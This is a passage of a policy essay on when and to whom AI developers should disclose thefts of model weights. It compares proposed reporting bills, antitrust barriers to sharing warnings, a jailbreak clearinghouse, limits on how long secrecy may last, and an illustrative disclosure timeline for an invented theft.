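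The government could also make the announcement itself, but federal employees commit a crime if they reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The fact of a theft is probably not a trade secret, but the abilities of an unreleased model might be. Officials might therefore hesitate to disclose those abilities, which software makers would most need to know.

### Proposals to make theft reportable

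Arnold and Llerena would address that problem by requiring developers to report thefts even when nobody has been hurt, and by giving the government the power to pass information to the public and to vulnerable companies. Under their proposal, an agency could change by regulation what developers must report, and investigate when a report leaves out something important. Clear confidentiality rules would protect the developer. The main weakness is that officials may still choose not to warn people, and Arnold and Llerena do not set a deadline.

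Representative Moran, a sponsor of the kill-switch bill, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. A developer would have seven days to tell the secretary of commerce about a theft of weights, or an attempt with a credible chance of success, and less time if serious harm was imminent. The report would have to name any suspected culprit and the weakness the intruder used. The maximum penalty would be $2 million for each day of violation, so a report filed 30 days late could cost the developer up to $60 million.

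In return, nobody could use the developer's report as evidence against it in court, and no federal, state or local agency could use the report to regulate it or punish it for anything except breaking the reporting rules. Investigators could still prove the same facts from other evidence. The protection should make companies more candid, but officials might receive a report of terrible security that they could not use to require improvements. The bill also lets the secretary share reports with other agencies. It has no specific provision for warning companies, though the secretary could use the information to prevent a danger.

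Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It copies much of California's definition of a critical safety incident but drops the condition that a theft must cause death or injury. Because the definition covers any unauthorized access to weights, it could produce the trivial reports discussed earlier. Reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the deadline as 72 hours. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive certain reports, which would make leaks more likely.

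Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill in Congress. It would give independent evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator's report would be a poor substitute for one from the developer, which might discover a theft months before the next assessment. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator might still worry about losing a client.

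The draft would also override certain state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*. Those laws do not currently require a report of a theft that has hurt nobody, so the immediate loss would be small. But depending on its final wording, the draft could stop California from requiring such reports in the future.

Hashim called Anthropic's draft AI safety bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill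 after a safety backlash*, 2026).

None of this is close to becoming law. Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

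### Proposals for sharing warnings

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on distillation and American companies' use of Chinese models. One group of its recommendations is headed "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses". Most of the recommendations listed in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) concern the models companies buy, such as a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. If developers were willing, a channel for sharing warnings about distillation could also carry warnings about theft.

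Antitrust law may discourage such sharing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law, but this assurance did not cover information that reveals business details or affects prices, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Telling a rival how an intruder got in should raise little difficulty, but describing what an unreleased model can do is riskier because the rival could change its plans in response.

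Schnabel and Crane (2026, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*) support a bill to remove antitrust uncertainty for legitimate security work. Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Any exemption should be narrow, because developers could otherwise use security meetings to agree on release dates or to agree not to disclose thefts of their models.

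Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, told the affected companies, and published advisories once they had made fixes. The finder agrees to wait, but no single company can suppress the finding forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks, which would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also grade how serious each report was, because developers have reason to play down reports about themselves.

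Such a body could help when an outsider, like a cloud provider, recognizes a stolen model. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Someone who wrote to a developer about a stolen copy of its model might get the same response.

A software maker can keep a flaw secret until it releases a fix, but nobody can fix stolen weights, so a waiting period after a theft would need a set end date. METR accepts in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developers need not announce dangerous abilities immediately, and notes that keeping a model secret gives it some protection. But after a theft, the thief already knows what the model can do, so continued secrecy mostly keeps defenders uninformed.

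| Proposal | Who decides what others hear | What protects the reporter | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena | The government, after a required report | Confidentiality rules | Officials receive the report and warn nobody |
| Moran's bill | Secretary of commerce | Exemption from records requests; limits on use in court and by regulators | Officials cannot use the report to require better security |
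| FRONTIER Act | Under secretary of commerce | Secure submission and redaction rules | Trivial reports, and leaks from many recipients |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, after an evaluator's report | Payment that does not depend on the evaluator's results | A theft between assessments goes unreported |
| Sharing between companies | The developer | Confidentiality agreements and perhaps an antitrust exemption | The developer stays silent, or rivals misuse the meetings |
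| Clearinghouse | An independent coordinator | Secure handling and a waiting period before publication | Developers ignore it, or a state breaks into it |

Moran's bill handles the first report best because it covers thefts that haven't hurt anyone and gives the developer a reason to be frank. It would work better if it added Arnold and Llerena's proposed power to warn others and set a deadline for using it.

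### How to keep secrecy from becoming permanent

A decision to keep a theft secret should expire unless someone renews it. The SEC delay already ends after at most 120 days, and the FBI reviews the secrecy of a national security letter three years after opening the investigation and again when the investigation closes. For a stolen model, whoever approves secrecy should record the reason and an expiry date, because a reason such as an unpatched flaw can disappear within weeks.

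Even a 120-day delay may be too long if the stolen model is good at hacking. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that a freely downloadable model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If a stolen model's lead also lasted five months, a 120-day delay would use up about four of the months when a warning would matter most.

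Telling Congress gives someone outside the executive branch a chance to object. Under Moran's bill, the secretary would inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours if a report involved an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. Eight of the ten would belong to the majority party in their chamber, because the bill lists committee chairs but not the senior members from the other party. Adding those members would be an easy improvement. Lawmakers who learn of a theft in secret can't warn anyone, but they can question officials and withhold money.

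Independent reviewers could check whether the reason for secrecy still holds. Arnold and Llerena think outside auditors would be well placed to gather the facts after an incident. In the strictest scheme that Mitch and colleagues outline, a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers and require incident reports, and could publish the names of those that broke the rules. Reviewers chosen and paid by the developer would be less convincing, and so would officials reviewing their own decision.

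Employees are the last safeguard. SB 53 protects them if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only employees whose job is to handle the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who manages the servers might not qualify, and the law does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper.

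The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements with outside testers to let the testers notify governments, and developers could put the same exception in their agreements with staff and contractors without waiting for the bill to pass. An employee who learned of the theft through a classified briefing should instead go to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee.

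### An illustrative timeline

The timeline below applies these considerations to an invented case. It is the author's own, and no law or agency prescribes it. In this case, a foreign intelligence service copies an unreleased model that is much better at hacking than anything publicly available. The developer is a listed American company, and the thief got in through an unpatched flaw in widely used software. Day 0 is Monday, March 1, 2027, when the developer confirms the copying and decides that the theft is material.

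| When | Who hears | What they hear | Why then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert, Friday, February 26 | FBI, by phone or in person | A suspected theft, with the evidence so far | The FBI may recognize the intruder, and any request to delay the SEC filing has to start there |
| Day 1, March 2 | Maker of the flawed software; other AI developers' security teams | The flaw and signs of the intruder, but not necessarily the theft | The thief could be using the same flaw elsewhere |
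| Day 4, March 5 | Major software makers, infrastructure operators, allied governments; senior members of the congressional intelligence committees from both parties | The theft and what the model can do, in as much detail as each needs | They can start repairs while the Attorney General delays the SEC filing, which is due that day |
| Day 30, March 31 | Investors and the public | The theft, the model's general abilities and practical advice, without a culprit | The software maker has released its fix, and the first delay ends on April 4 |
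| Day 120, June 29 | The public, or Congress in secret | The culprit and the government's response, or written reasons for withholding the name and a date for the next review | Officials have had time to check the evidence and choose a response |

The developer would send the first two rounds of notices without waiting for permission. The Attorney General would then decide whether the SEC filing could wait. Naming the culprit should be mostly the government's decision, because the government is likely to have the best evidence and would have to deal with the foreign state afterward.

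The delay on day 4 is the most debatable step. The unpatched flaw justifies it. If there were no such flaw, the developer should file and speak publicly on March 5. If the software maker finishes its fix on day 12, the public statement should follow within days. The developer should have a statement ready from day 4 in case of a leak.

The table omits the EU's AI Office because an internal prototype may fall outside its rules. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice and the model is covered, a report to the Office would be due by March 6.

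### Changing one fact at a time

If the state had stolen a model the developer had already released, the FBI and the software maker should hear just as quickly, because the flaw is equally dangerous. The warning to infrastructure operators could wait until day 30, since attackers have already had some access to the model and defenders have had time to test it. Operators should still be warned, because the thief can remove the safeguards that limited other users. The report to the AI Office would clearly be due by March 6 if the developer sells the model in Europe and has signed the code. The SEC filing might no longer be required if losing the model would make little difference to investors.

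If a criminal gang had stolen the unreleased model, the public warning would come by day 4 instead of day 30, because a gang could attack family doctors and small businesses that nobody can warn privately. The developer could leave the unpatched flaw out of the statement and still tell people to update their software and check unexpected requests for money. The FBI might ask for a few more days to make an arrest, but the delay is worth accepting only if the gang has not started using the model or selling copies. Naming the culprit could also come sooner, because accusing a gang carries less diplomatic risk.

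If the thief had posted the weights online, the developer would give almost every notice on the first day. It should confirm the leak within hours, ask websites to remove the files and publish its advice on defending against the model. A confidential warning would add little when anyone can download the copy, and a delayed SEC filing would be hard to justify. The developer should still tell the software maker about the flaw privately. The timing of the accusation would not change, because a posted file gives little evidence of who posted it.

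If the evidence were uncertain, the developer would keep the same dates for the private notices but delay the public ones. Suppose the logs show an intruder and a large outbound transfer, but nobody can tell what was in it. The developer should still call the FBI on February 26 and warn the software maker on day 1, because neither step requires proof that the weights were taken. It should wait to warn infrastructure operators until it looks more likely than not that the weights were copied, unless attacks have begun.

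The SEC's four-day period would not start until the developer judged the theft material. The developer might set day 14 for that decision and ask outside investigators to examine the logs before then. If the investigators still could not tell whether the weights had been stolen, the developer could announce the intrusion and say that it had not ruled out their theft.
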